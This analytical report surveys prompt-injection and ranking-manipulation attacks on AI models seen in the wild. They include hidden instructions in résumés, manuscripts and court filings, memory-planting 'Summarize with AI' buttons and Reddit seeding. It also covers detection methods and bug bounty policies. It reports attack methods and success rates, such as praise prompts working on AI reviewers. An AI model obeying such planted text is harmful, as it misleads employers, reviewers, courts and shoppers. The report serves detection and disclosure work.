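Because the success rate is low, an injection's age in the archive data is weak evidence that it worked. An injection costs almost nothing to leave in place, so a site owner has little reason to remove one that doesn't work, and text that has been on a page for a year may never have made any money. A zero-day that someone is still paying for after a year is much better evidence of a working exploit.

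### Hidden text in résumés

The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues used two collections from hireEZ. Their detector flagged 993 of 83,277 résumés (1.19%) from a candidate-matching product, covering July 2024 to November 2025. It also flagged 1,037 of 113,405 résumés (0.91%) from employers' applicant-tracking systems, covering July 2019 to December 2025.

Zhang and colleagues call these figures conservative because a detector can miss hidden text. But they also estimated that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, and removing those would reduce the two shares to about 1.0% and 0.8%. If the detector missed very little, the true shares could be slightly lower than reported.

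More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. The hidden text was most often a list of skills, but some applicants hid invented experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, roughly 1 in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. Most of these combined several kinds of instruction. None used the strange-looking strings that academic researchers generate by optimising text against a particular model.

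Hidden keywords may be popular because they can also influence older software that simply matches words, so applicants don't need to know whether an employer uses an AI model. The practice was spread across many occupations. Technology workers submitted the most flagged résumés, but only because so many of them applied. Their résumés were flagged at close to the average rate.

The researchers deliberately didn't test whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. Kingery quotes one of them, Neil Gong, as saying the attacks "would have been completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence on that point.

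### A falling share and a sevenfold rise

In the applicant-tracking data, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the candidate-matching data, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% between July 2024 and late 2025.

Kingery writes in a Duke University article about the same study that the trend is accelerating and that numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Both can be true, because the article gives the number of résumés with hidden text and the paper gives their share of the total. If the share fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold.

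The sevenfold rise matters to whoever checks the résumés. But a smaller share of résumés contained hidden text at the end of the period than at the start, so the rise doesn't show that applicants were becoming more willing to hide text.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. Applicants may also have little reason to hide keywords now that AI writing tools can put every relevant one into the visible text. If so, part of the decline would come from applicants switching to a form of tuning that the detector couldn't pick up.

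### Other estimates for résumés

The staffing company ManpowerGroup says about 10% of résumés contain hidden text, ten times the hireEZ figure. In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 41% of US job seekers admitted to the practice.

The survey and hireEZ figures could differ widely and both be right, because the survey counted people and hireEZ counted documents. If 41% of applicants put the hidden text in 1% of résumés, each of them would have used it in about one application in 40, which is plausible for people who tried it once or twice. Some respondents may also have meant something milder, such as copying visible keywords from a job advertisement.

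ManpowerGroup's figure is harder to reconcile because it also counts résumés. A broader definition that includes harmless hidden text left by templates and file conversions might explain some of the gap. But only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés contained anything suspicious enough to need a second check, so a broader definition alone probably wouldn't produce 10%. The companies may also attract different applicants. The hireEZ figure deserves the most weight because Zhang and colleagues published their method and checked samples by hand.

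Hidden prompts can still be common among the applications for a particular job. In July 2026 Ya'el Courtney, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, found them in several applications for one lab technician post, according to Search Engine Journal. Some included an instruction for the AI not to reveal that the prompt existed.

### Promotional "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026 Microsoft described a trick used in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites. The button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations about other topics.

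Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

The researchers traced the practice to free tools available to anyone online, including ready-made code and a website that generated the links. The tools' makers advertised them as a "growth hack". The method was therefore no secret, and any competitor could have installed the same button.

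Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. It said it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported earlier, so it must have known about some version of the problem before February. Its defences cover its own assistant, Copilot, but the links also targeted other companies' assistants, and those companies may have learned of the links at different times.

### Hidden prompts in academic manuscripts

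Many academics suspect that reviewers paste manuscripts into an AI model instead of reading them. In November 2024 Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, suggested on social media that authors who received harsh AI-written reviews could hide guidance for the AI in their papers. The practice may have started with that post, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Gelman's *Hey, Neurips and ICML* also points to a research paper from 2 December 2024 that examined the idea to expose the danger.

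Nikkei Asia reported on 1 July 2025 that authors were hiding prompts in their manuscripts. Lin (2025) then searched the preprint server arXiv and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than Nikkei, as described in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Two of them were first versions posted in January 2025, so the earliest known use came within about two months of Lorraine's post and at least five months before the Nikkei story.

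The 18 manuscripts Lin examined contained only six different prompts, and seven used the same sentence. Lin takes this as a sign that authors were sharing prompts. Some authors apologised, while others claimed that they had been setting a trap for reviewers who used AI. Lin doubts this because a neutral instruction could have served as a trap, but these were all instructions to give praise.

Authors had good reason to remove a prompt before making a manuscript public, since only the reviewers' AI needed to see it. Lin's count therefore covers only those who forgot or didn't bother to remove it. Gelman suggested that conferences search the original submissions, which they presumably keep. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports that the organisers of ICML 2025 found similar prompts in papers they had accepted. Willison (2025) quotes their statement, which called the practice scientific misconduct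 even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use AI.

Hidden prompts still worked on AI reviewers a year later. Search Engine Journal describes a July 2026 study in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin had ChatGPT and Gemini review 100 real papers. Hidden instructions to write a positive review succeeded more than 98% of the time. Lin had found that such prompts did nothing when the human reviewer explicitly asked for criticism, so the result depends on how the human reviewer words the request.

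Injections on web pages succeeded only 1.6% of the time, probably in part because many of them told the model to abandon its task and do something absurd, while praise fits the task of writing a review. If so, the injections that are easiest to find may also be the least effective.

Conference organisers have also used this weakness. ICML 2026 hid text in the manuscripts it sent to reviewers, and caught reviewers who broke its rules on AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. So at least some of the models that reviewers used were still following instructions in hidden text in early 2026.

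### Peptide sellers on Reddit

Chatbots often draw on Reddit when they answer questions. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), published on 3 June 2026, reported that the moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in late May. The moderators said that companies selling these products had been flooding the forum to influence chatbots' answers.

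All of this text was visible. The sellers were exploiting the chatbots' reliance on a popular forum, and the moderators noticed because the posts were making the forum worse for its human members. The moderators could see how many posts there were but not how they affected the chatbots, and they gave no start date for the posts.

Twelve days later Koebler covered research in which a 13-word snippet on a site like Reddit was enough to make AI agents repeat spam fairly consistently. That makes the sellers' plan plausible, but it doesn't show that their own posts worked. The ban covers only one forum, so the sellers could move elsewhere, and it doesn't change how any chatbot treats Reddit.

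### Hidden text in court filings

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing tiny white text that instructed any AI model reading it to agree with him. The court noticed that the filing had more white space than his earlier ones and issued an order about the concealed text on 31 July, so detection took at most a week. On 6 August, the judge barred him from filing electronically. The case appears to be the first confirmed attempt of its kind in an American court, according to *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026).

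The attempt could not have influenced the court, which doesn't use AI to process documents. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a test in which ChatGPT ruled against the motion and said it had noticed and ignored the hidden text. The man called the filing an "audit" of whether the court used AI. As with the authors who claimed to be setting traps, it is hard to tell whether this was a genuine test or an excuse made after somebody else exposed the text.

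The fine in Pará, Brazil, dates from 12 May 2026, but the case number is from 2025. If the hidden command was in the original claim, it had been in the file for at least four months by the time of the fine, although the court may have noticed it earlier. In another case, in the Brazilian state of Bahia, the court's own AI tool spotted the hidden prompt, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

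### What the dates show

The table gives the dates that the evidence supports for the four main cases. "By" means the event happened on or before that date.

| Case | First use | First public description | First knowledge by the developer | Working countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | By February 2026 | By February 2026 | By February 2026 (Microsoft) | Partial, by February 2026 (Copilot) |
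| Prompts in manuscripts | By January 2025 | November 2024 | | |
| Peptide posts on Reddit | By May 2026 | May 2026 | | |
| Connecticut court filing | 24 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | | |

The dates in the table are too incomplete to calculate the time to detection for any of these cases. Only one row has a date for when the developer knew, and it is the latest possible date in a case where the date of first use is also uncertain. A blank means there is no public record of when the developer learned about that use, though the developer may still have known.

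For manuscripts, the exploit was described publicly before its first known use. Lorraine's post informed developers, conferences and authors at the same time, and some authors acted on it within weeks. The exploit spread despite being public because there was no quick fix and few people were checking.

People also discovered these exploits without studying how an AI model behaved. Microsoft looked at email links, the moderators were dealing with spam, and the court in Connecticut noticed blank space on a page. They would have had no reason to look for an exploit that left no such traces.

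The clearest dates come from an exploit that researchers found and reported. A team including Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University showed that hidden instructions in calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini assistant open windows and turn on a boiler. The researchers told Google in February 2025 and went public that August, by which time Google had added defences, according to Search Engine Journal. Because this was a demonstration rather than a way to make money, there is no interval between first profitable use and detection to measure.

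### Were people keeping these exploits secret?

Much of this evidence suggests that the exploits were not generally kept secret. Job applicants learned how to hide text from videos and free templates, businesses installed buttons that anyone could download, and academics copied each other's prompts. Even the web injections mostly reused a few wordings.

This is roughly what the economic theory predicts for applicants, who rarely compete with the people they teach. The makers of the button tools fit the theory less obviously, because they gave away a trick that a consultant could have sold. They may have wanted attention more than fees, or the trick may have been too easy to copy for anyone to charge much. The trick also helps each company less as more of its competitors use it, because an assistant that remembers every company in an industry as a trusted source would not favour any of them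 on that basis.

But the evidence is heavily biased towards exploits that became public. Suppose 100 people each find a different exploit. Five of them publish, and 200 others copy each published exploit. The other 95 keep quiet, and each has a 2% chance of exposure. A search would then find about 1,000 people using a shared exploit and two using a secret one. Almost every exploit user in the data would appear to be using a widely shared exploit, although 95% of the finders had hoarded theirs.

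The search methods add to this bias. Khodayari and colleagues built their list of phrases from published attacks, so they could find variations on known tricks but not new tricks. They also point out that Common Crawl would not record an injection that a site showed only to particular AI agents. Lin searched for wording that had already appeared in the press. Zhang and colleagues could find hidden text regardless of what it said, but not a visible sentence that happened to sway a model.

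Of the 363 templates in the web study, 144 appeared only once. All 144 contained a phrase already on the researchers' list, so they could be new versions of public tricks rather than exploits their writers kept secret.

All of these searches would have missed the headphone seller's sentence, because it is visible and true and contains no command. These methods are therefore least able to find the kind of exploit that, in theory, people are most likely to hoard. The peptide sellers came closest to that kind, and the moderators caught them because there were so many posts. A company that posted one believable comment a week might still be doing so undetected.

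## Signals that can reveal an unreported exploit

Anyone who has a document can check it for hidden text. Noticing that a visible sentence sways a model also requires seeing which options the model chose or running the model. Deployers and developers can do both, though they may have no particular reason to look.

### Traces in the document

Hidden text makes the text that software extracts from a page differ from what a person sees. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors based on this difference for their study of hireEZ's résumés.

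The Hybrid Cascade Detector first checks a PDF for tiny type, text colours close to the background, and areas that contain text but show almost no ink or contrast. An AI model then reads only the suspicious excerpts and classifies each as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. This costs an average of $0.0001 per file.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer turns every page into an image, extracts the text separately, and uses a model that can read images to find words that are in the text but not in the image. It doesn't depend on a list of hiding methods, so it might catch a new one. But it costs 134 times as much, takes about 25 seconds per file instead of 1.35, and sometimes timed out on very long résumés.

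Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Contained an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade Detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Discrepancy Analyzer only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was about 86.1% for the Cascade Detector and 92.7% for the Discrepancy Analyzer. Decorative text and leftover watermarks misled the Cascade Detector, while the Discrepancy Analyzer sometimes flagged clearly visible text as hidden. Their mistakes differed, which is probably why a flag from both was much more reliable than a flag from one.

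The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because finding no injections in 100 résumés is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the detectors would have missed roughly 1,800 injections, more than twice as many as they found.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When what a detector looks for is rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose 1% of résumés contain hidden text, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the résumés without it. Out of 10,000 résumés, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 that contain hidden text and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so only about 48% of its 189 flags are correct.

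Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of flags that are correct to 90%, while catching every injection would raise it only to 50%. The Cascade Detector does well because it wrongly flagged only about 110 of 61,300 honest résumés, or 0.18%.

The hypothetical detector's flags would be correct less often if its target were rarer. Only about 1 résumé in 1,400 in the hireEZ collections contained a hidden instruction. If the detector looked only for such instructions, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

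Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 1% of which contained injections. DataSentinel caught 87% of the injections, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct because it flagged nearly every résumé. About half of the flags from PromptArmor and PromptGuard were correct, but they caught only 7% and 5% of the injections. They look for commands, while most of the injections were hidden lists of skills, which look like ordinary résumé text once software has extracted them.

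Web searches have the same problem. Google reported in an April 2026 blog post that it had searched Common Crawl for popular injection phrases and that most matches were harmless, often because the page was a research paper or article about injection. It used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and people reviewed what was left. Google acknowledged that this approach might miss uncommon wording. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only about half of their matches.

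### Traces in the model's choices

A deployer can also look for features that are more common in the listings its AI recommends than in listings overall. Suppose 5% of headphone listings mention how many buyers keep the product, but 12% of the listings that an AI shopping assistant recommends do. The deployer can find this difference without suspecting such statements in advance.

That doesn't prove there is a quirk. The assistant may be picking better headphones, since sellers whose headphones are rarely returned have more reason to mention it. The shop could remove some of this doubt by comparing listings with the same price, rating and return rate. It would also have to allow for coincidence. If it checked 10,000 phrases using the usual 5% significance threshold, about 500 would seem to matter by chance.

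A sudden rise in rank without any improvement in the product is a more specific clue. In tests reported in *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), adding an invented story about comparing brands moved a car-engine hose from tenth place to first. A shop that keeps old versions of its listings could have the same model rank the old and new texts against the same competitors. Any consistent difference must then come from the edit, not from a model update or a change in demand, though the edit may still be fair.

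Disagreement between models could reveal a quirk that only one of them has, but language models tend to share quirks. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ways of editing a product description on four language models. The edits that worked best on one model also tended to work best on the others, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. The size of the gains varied more, with one general rewrite helping 3.4 times as much on Mistral 7B as on GPT-4o-mini.

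Nimase and colleagues also used a cross-encoder, which scores how well each product matches the query without reading the rest of the list. It disagreed much more with the language models, with rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.59. Adding quotations to a description moved a product up by about a tenth of the list with Llama 3.1 8B and down by about a tenth with the cross-encoder. A deployer could therefore look for products that language models favour but a cross-encoder doesn't. The cross-encoder has its own weaknesses, so a disagreement only justifies a closer look.

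A second model can also check the first one's reasoning before the final judgement. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models* with nine models and four known biases, such as deference to authority. Accuracy on the biased questions was 80.5% without a check, 82.4% with the best single checker, and 88.4% when the researchers used earlier results to select the checker. The best checker depended on the bias, and a model that resisted a bias itself was not necessarily good at spotting it in another model's reasoning. The smaller improvement is probably more realistic for a quirk that nobody has identified.

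Versions of the same model can also rank products differently, as the Gemini 2.5 Flash update showed. A developer could rerun old requests on a new version and inspect the products whose rank changed most. This would reveal only quirks that the update altered.

### Randomised audits

An audit can find a quirk before anyone reports or even uses it. The auditor changes one irrelevant feature at random and records what the model chooses, as Allouah and colleagues did when they shuffled the products in their mock shop. Because the order was random, they could separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of its quality.

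The number of trials depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of choices needed with each version of a listing is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average chance that the model chooses the product and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance threshold. Suppose a product normally wins one time in eight. Detecting a rise of 5 percentage points takes about 800 choices per version, and a rise of 2 points takes about 4,700. The 200 purchases before and after each title rewrite in the mock shop could reliably reveal only gains of about 11 points, which may be one reason why most of the rewrites seemed to do nothing.

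Automation makes it affordable to test one phrase, but not every possible phrase. Testing 10,000 phrases for a 5-point effect would take about 16 million choices. At a tenth of a cent each, that is $16,000 for one product category and one version of one model. Retesting the phrases that appear to work would remove most of the false positives, but the auditor still has to decide which phrases to try.

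An AI system can propose some of the candidates. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for auditing reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The method generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and tests them on pairs of answers that differ in the suspected feature. The researchers identified six possible quirks, more specific than familiar ones such as a preference for long answers. They retrained three reward models on examples in which the weaker answer had the irrelevant feature, and all three became harder to mislead. A similar audit of a shopping assistant could find a profitable wording without help from sellers.

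An audit reveals a quirk in a model but doesn't show whether anyone is profiting from it. To find out, the deployer has to search its listings for the wording that triggers the quirk, and some sellers will have used that wording innocently. But the developer can fix the quirk without knowing who was using it.

### Traces in the market

People who sell an exploit have to tell customers that it exists, so tutorials, software and consultants' brochures are public clues. Job advertisements for people who can get a particular assistant to rank a product higher are also clues. Clues that name a method are the most informative. A job advertisement usually shows only that a company wants better rankings, as most companies do.

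Complaints from losing competitors can also reveal an exploit. Competitors know their products well and may notice when a rival rises in the ranking for no good reason. But most losers will have lost fairly, so complaints have the same base-rate problem as résumé flags. A complaint that includes the rival's old and new text would be much easier to check.

Some developers do follow these clues. Microsoft traced the "Summarize with AI" links back to the free tools behind them. One of the promotional injections in Google's scan looked like the output of an automated search-optimisation product. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint also saw shared templates on several domains as a sign of organised tools. Identifying one tool can expose all its customers. In each case, though, the investigators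 started from suspicious text rather than an advertisement.

The press can also expose an exploit. China now has voluntary standards for companies that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which makes content more prominent in AI answers. According to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026), the standards followed a television scandal and cover contracts, prices, measures of visibility and manipulation.

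Proving that a service changed an AI system's answers is harder than finding the service. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, an article on where optimisation ends and "poisoning" begins, the competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (2026) argue that a single AI answer can't prove this because the same question may get a different answer next time. They recommend combining repeated tests over time with evidence of unusual citation patterns and records of when and where the company placed its content. They also want sellers and GEO firms to keep such records. Those records could show the date of first use.

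### What developers can see in usage data

Many sellers now use AI models to write their listings, so the model's developer may have a record of an exploit's creation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to look for misuse it hasn't anticipated. An AI model summarises each conversation, software groups the summaries by meaning, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts can then look through the groups instead of reading millions of conversations. In a test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

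In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. After reviewing the accounts, investigators concluded that they were coordinated and removed them.

This is close to the kind of marketing exploit a developer would want to find, but Clio detected it because there was so much of it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the system isn't useful for rare behaviour and can't prove that something isn't happening. It also analyses only conversations, not what people do with the text afterwards, so a headphone seller who asks for a better product description looks like every other shopkeeper making the same request.

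A seller who tests wordings systematically is easier to spot. One automated search that Nimase and colleagues tested needed an average of 74 rankings per product, so a developer might notice dozens of nearly identical requests. But the seller can avoid being noticed this way by searching on a downloaded model, which sends the developer no logs. Wordings found on Llama 3.1 8B kept most of their effect on models from Qwen and Mistral, and about half of it on GPT-4o-mini.

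Developers' public reports on misuse concentrate on activity more dangerous than manipulated shopping or hiring decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists the report's seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Manipulated shopping or hiring decisions are not a separate area, though some cases could count as fraud. Anthropic may also monitor activity it doesn't report publicly.

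Anthropic has the means to investigate. In an analysis of hacking, it described 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation and banned over a one-year period. But hacking requests often look dangerous, which probably makes them easier to detect than a request for a persuasive sentence about headphones.

### Estimating what is still hidden

Two incomplete searches can help estimate how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

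Suppose one team finds 40 quirks in a model and another team, working independently, finds 30. Twelve are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all quirks, its list of 30 implies a total of 100:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different quirks, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. The estimate is rough because the teams found only 12 quirks in common, and the plausible range for the total is about 65 to 130.

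After correction for false alarms, the Cascade Detector found about 683 injected résumés and the Discrepancy Analyzer found 558, with 517 in common. The estimated total is therefore 683 × 558 / 517, or about 737. Together the detectors found about 724, which leaves an estimated 13 undetected.

That estimate is almost certainly too low, because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent. Both detectors look for text that people can't see, so they are likely to miss the same injections. Both would almost certainly have missed a résumé that used visible wording tuned to get a better rating from a model.

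This error can be large. Suppose a model has 100 quirks, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and each of two teams finds 60% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 32.5 quirks, and about 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 58, so the teams would believe that only about 11 quirks remained unseen, when the true number is 53.

Estimates can also be too high. If the teams disagree about whether two phrasings are the same quirk, they may count fewer matches. With six matches instead of 12, the first example would give a total of 200. The teams also need to test the same version of the model, since an update between the searches could remove some quirks and create others.

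A second search is most useful when it works very differently from the first. For example, a randomised audit and a review of winning listings would probably share fewer blind spots than two phrase searches.

### Visible text tuned to a model

Yu and colleagues tried to detect visible tuning by its persuasiveness. An AI judge scores each listing for five devices: appeals to authority, popularity claims, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. In practice, the system flags a listing when one device is very strong. Two simpler checks are meant to catch unnatural strings of words and exaggerated relevance.

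On 1,152 manipulated product listings and web pages, the system caught 89.6% of texts that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those that imitated customer reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. A safety classifier caught almost none of the manipulated texts because nothing in them was harmful, and a filter for unnatural language caught only 3% to 5%.

At these error rates, the system would correctly flag about 9,300 listings and wrongly flag about 11,900 in a catalogue of a million where 1% were manipulated. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, wrote the manipulations, ranked the listings and acted as the judge, and it may recognise its own writing unusually well. One author is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

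Subtler edits mostly escaped detection. Yu and colleagues tested texts that listed every imaginable use for a product. These improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches, and the detection system caught 0.8% of them. Shortening the manipulations to the length of an honest description removed most of their effect, but the system usually missed those that still worked.

Nimase and colleagues asked their judge the broader question of whether a description contained anything meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They allowed the judge to flag 6% of honest texts.

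| Edit to the description | Flagged by Yu and colleagues' system | Flagged by Nimase and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 70% | 76% |
| Added citations | 13% | 63% |
| Added statistics | 3% | 74% |
| More authoritative tone | 2% | 10% |

The higher tolerance for false alarms explains some of the difference, and the wording of the question probably explains some of the rest. Neither judge was good at detecting a confident tone. Authoritative rewrites kept more than 90% of their average gain in rank after the flagged texts were removed. Adding a filter for promotional words caught more of them, but the two filters together flagged 10% of honest texts. Settings also transferred badly between catalogues. A threshold meant to flag 5% of honest texts flagged 43% in a collection that Nimase and colleagues had not used to set it.

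A deployer can have an AI model paraphrase every listing before ranking it, instead of trying to detect manipulated ones. In a test of 51 successful edits that added material, stuffed in keywords or made the tone more authoritative, paraphrasing blocked 35, while Yu and colleagues' detector blocked 10. In another test, however, paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest sellers' products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector. Paraphrasing could also stop an exploit without the deployer or developer learning that it existed.

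The headphone seller's sentence would probably pass both judges. It is short and true, and Yu and colleagues told their judge to give a low score to plain facts, such as a star rating. An audit could find the quirk if somebody thought to test that wording. Otherwise, the best chance of discovering it is if other sellers start using the sentence.

Copying makes the sentence easier to find. A search for repeated text can pick out five hundred listings with the same unusual claim, much as a few templates accounted for most of the injections on the web. Requests for similar sentences may cluster in a developer's usage data. A shop can also learn more from its sales data, because it can compare many sellers who use the sentence with many who don't.

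In the earlier example with four headphone sellers, each seller who used the sentence earned three times as much as each one who didn't, whether one, two or three sellers were using it. A shop can measure that difference best when about half its sellers use the sentence. Once they all do, the shop has no non-users to compare them with, so it can no longer detect the quirk from sales data.

A seller who keeps the wording secret gives the shop little to notice until someone else finds it too. If the copies eventually reveal the exploit, the shop can search its archive for the earliest listing that contained the sentence, and may find that the first seller had used it for years.

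## Reporting programmes and whether they compete with silence

A developer could learn about the headphone sentence years earlier if the seller reported it. For that to happen, a programme would have to accept such reports and offer the seller more than they gain by staying silent.

### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports of flaws (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025). They took the companies from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, then looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. About 40% of the companies paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address and 36% had no reporting channel.

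Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers read those passages closely and compared them with archived versions up to August 2025. They sorted all 264 companies into three groups:

- Proactive companies (17%) explain how to report AI flaws, though some send them to a separate address that pays nothing.
- Silent companies (44%) have a policy or a contact address that doesn't mention AI.
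- Restrictive companies (39%) refuse AI reports or have no channel.

The label "restrictive" suggests more hostility than the researchers found. Of the 103 companies in that group, 96 had no reporting channel, and only seven refused AI reports outright. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. A company may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw.

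Companies that mentioned AI were most willing to accept flaws resembling ordinary security problems. They accepted flaws involving access to data or permissions in all 17 mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reports of model quirks are unlikely to be accepted. None of the named categories covers a model that favours a product, applicant or web page for an irrelevant reason.

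The companies' reasons for excluding other AI flaws would also apply to many quirks, and all of them could apply to a mild preference for cheerful wording. Eight companies said a flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven said it was expected behaviour, and five said nobody could reproduce it consistently. Others called the risk low or said they couldn't patch the flaw.

### Would anyone pay for the headphone sentence?

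Google once offered money for something fairly similar. A version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* from before October 2025 listed, as an example of a qualifying report, a technique for inflating a business's Google Maps rating with fake reviews that Google's systems miss. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on the likely harm and how easily an attacker could cause it. Naming a particular business with suspicious ratings did not qualify. Google wanted the method, which the person using it knows but a suspicious competitor usually doesn't.

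The same rules were more restrictive about AI models. They covered prompt injections into tools whose responses feed decisions that directly affect users, which might have included a hidden command in a résumé. They excluded wrong outputs without a "compelling attack scenario", which a true sentence about returned headphones probably wouldn't have provided.

Google then moved AI issues into a separate programme, announced in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top standard reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a major product, such as the AI features in Google Search. Jailbreaks and prompt injections don't qualify on their own, but an injection can qualify because of what it causes. Particle News gives the example of an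 injection that opens a smart lock, and reports a cap of $5,000 for "context manipulation". That category seems to cover lasting changes to a victim's AI environment, so it might include the "Summarize with AI" buttons that planted a company's name in an assistant's memory.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty programme for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500. A hidden command that made an agent buy the wrong headphones might qualify if OpenAI considered the purchase harmful enough. The seller's visible sentence doesn't hijack the agent, so it would have to qualify under a clause that lets OpenAI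 consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Retraining a model to ignore one kind of phrasing may not count as a specific remedy.

Under its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic's main bounty programme excludes problems with what a model writes, including jailbreaks and hallucinations. Researchers can report these problems to a separate email address, but the policy promises no reward for such reports.

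Microsoft changed the AI parts of its policy more often than any other company in the survey, mainly to adjust rewards. According to Piao and colleagues, it defines one type of eligible flaw as an input that produces "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Most model quirks would not meet that definition because they only change the odds of a recommendation.

| Programme | Closest match to a model quirk | Top reward |
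|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse programme before October 2025 | Inflating a Maps rating | $13,337 |
| Google, AI programme | Lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | $5,000 for this category |
| OpenAI, safety programme | Text that hijacks a user's agent | $7,500 |
| Anthropic, main programme | Email address for model problems | None promised |

None of these programmes appears to invite reports that harmless-looking text can sway a model's rankings, hiring decisions or recommendations. Two travel companies, Priceline and Skyscanner, may come closer. Piao and colleagues list both among the nine companies that most actively support AI reports. Priceline reviews AI flaws individually and pays for those that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". Skyscanner gives testers an example query for finding bias in its AI, though it may mean bias against groups of people. Both companies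 help customers choose between flights or hotels, so a skewed recommendation is a fault in their own product. Deployers may therefore have more reason than developers to buy this kind of report.

### What happens to people who report jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also come from the way a model responds to text, and researchers have been trying to report them for years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe what usually happens when they do in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both have experienced the problem themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they are informed but not neutral.

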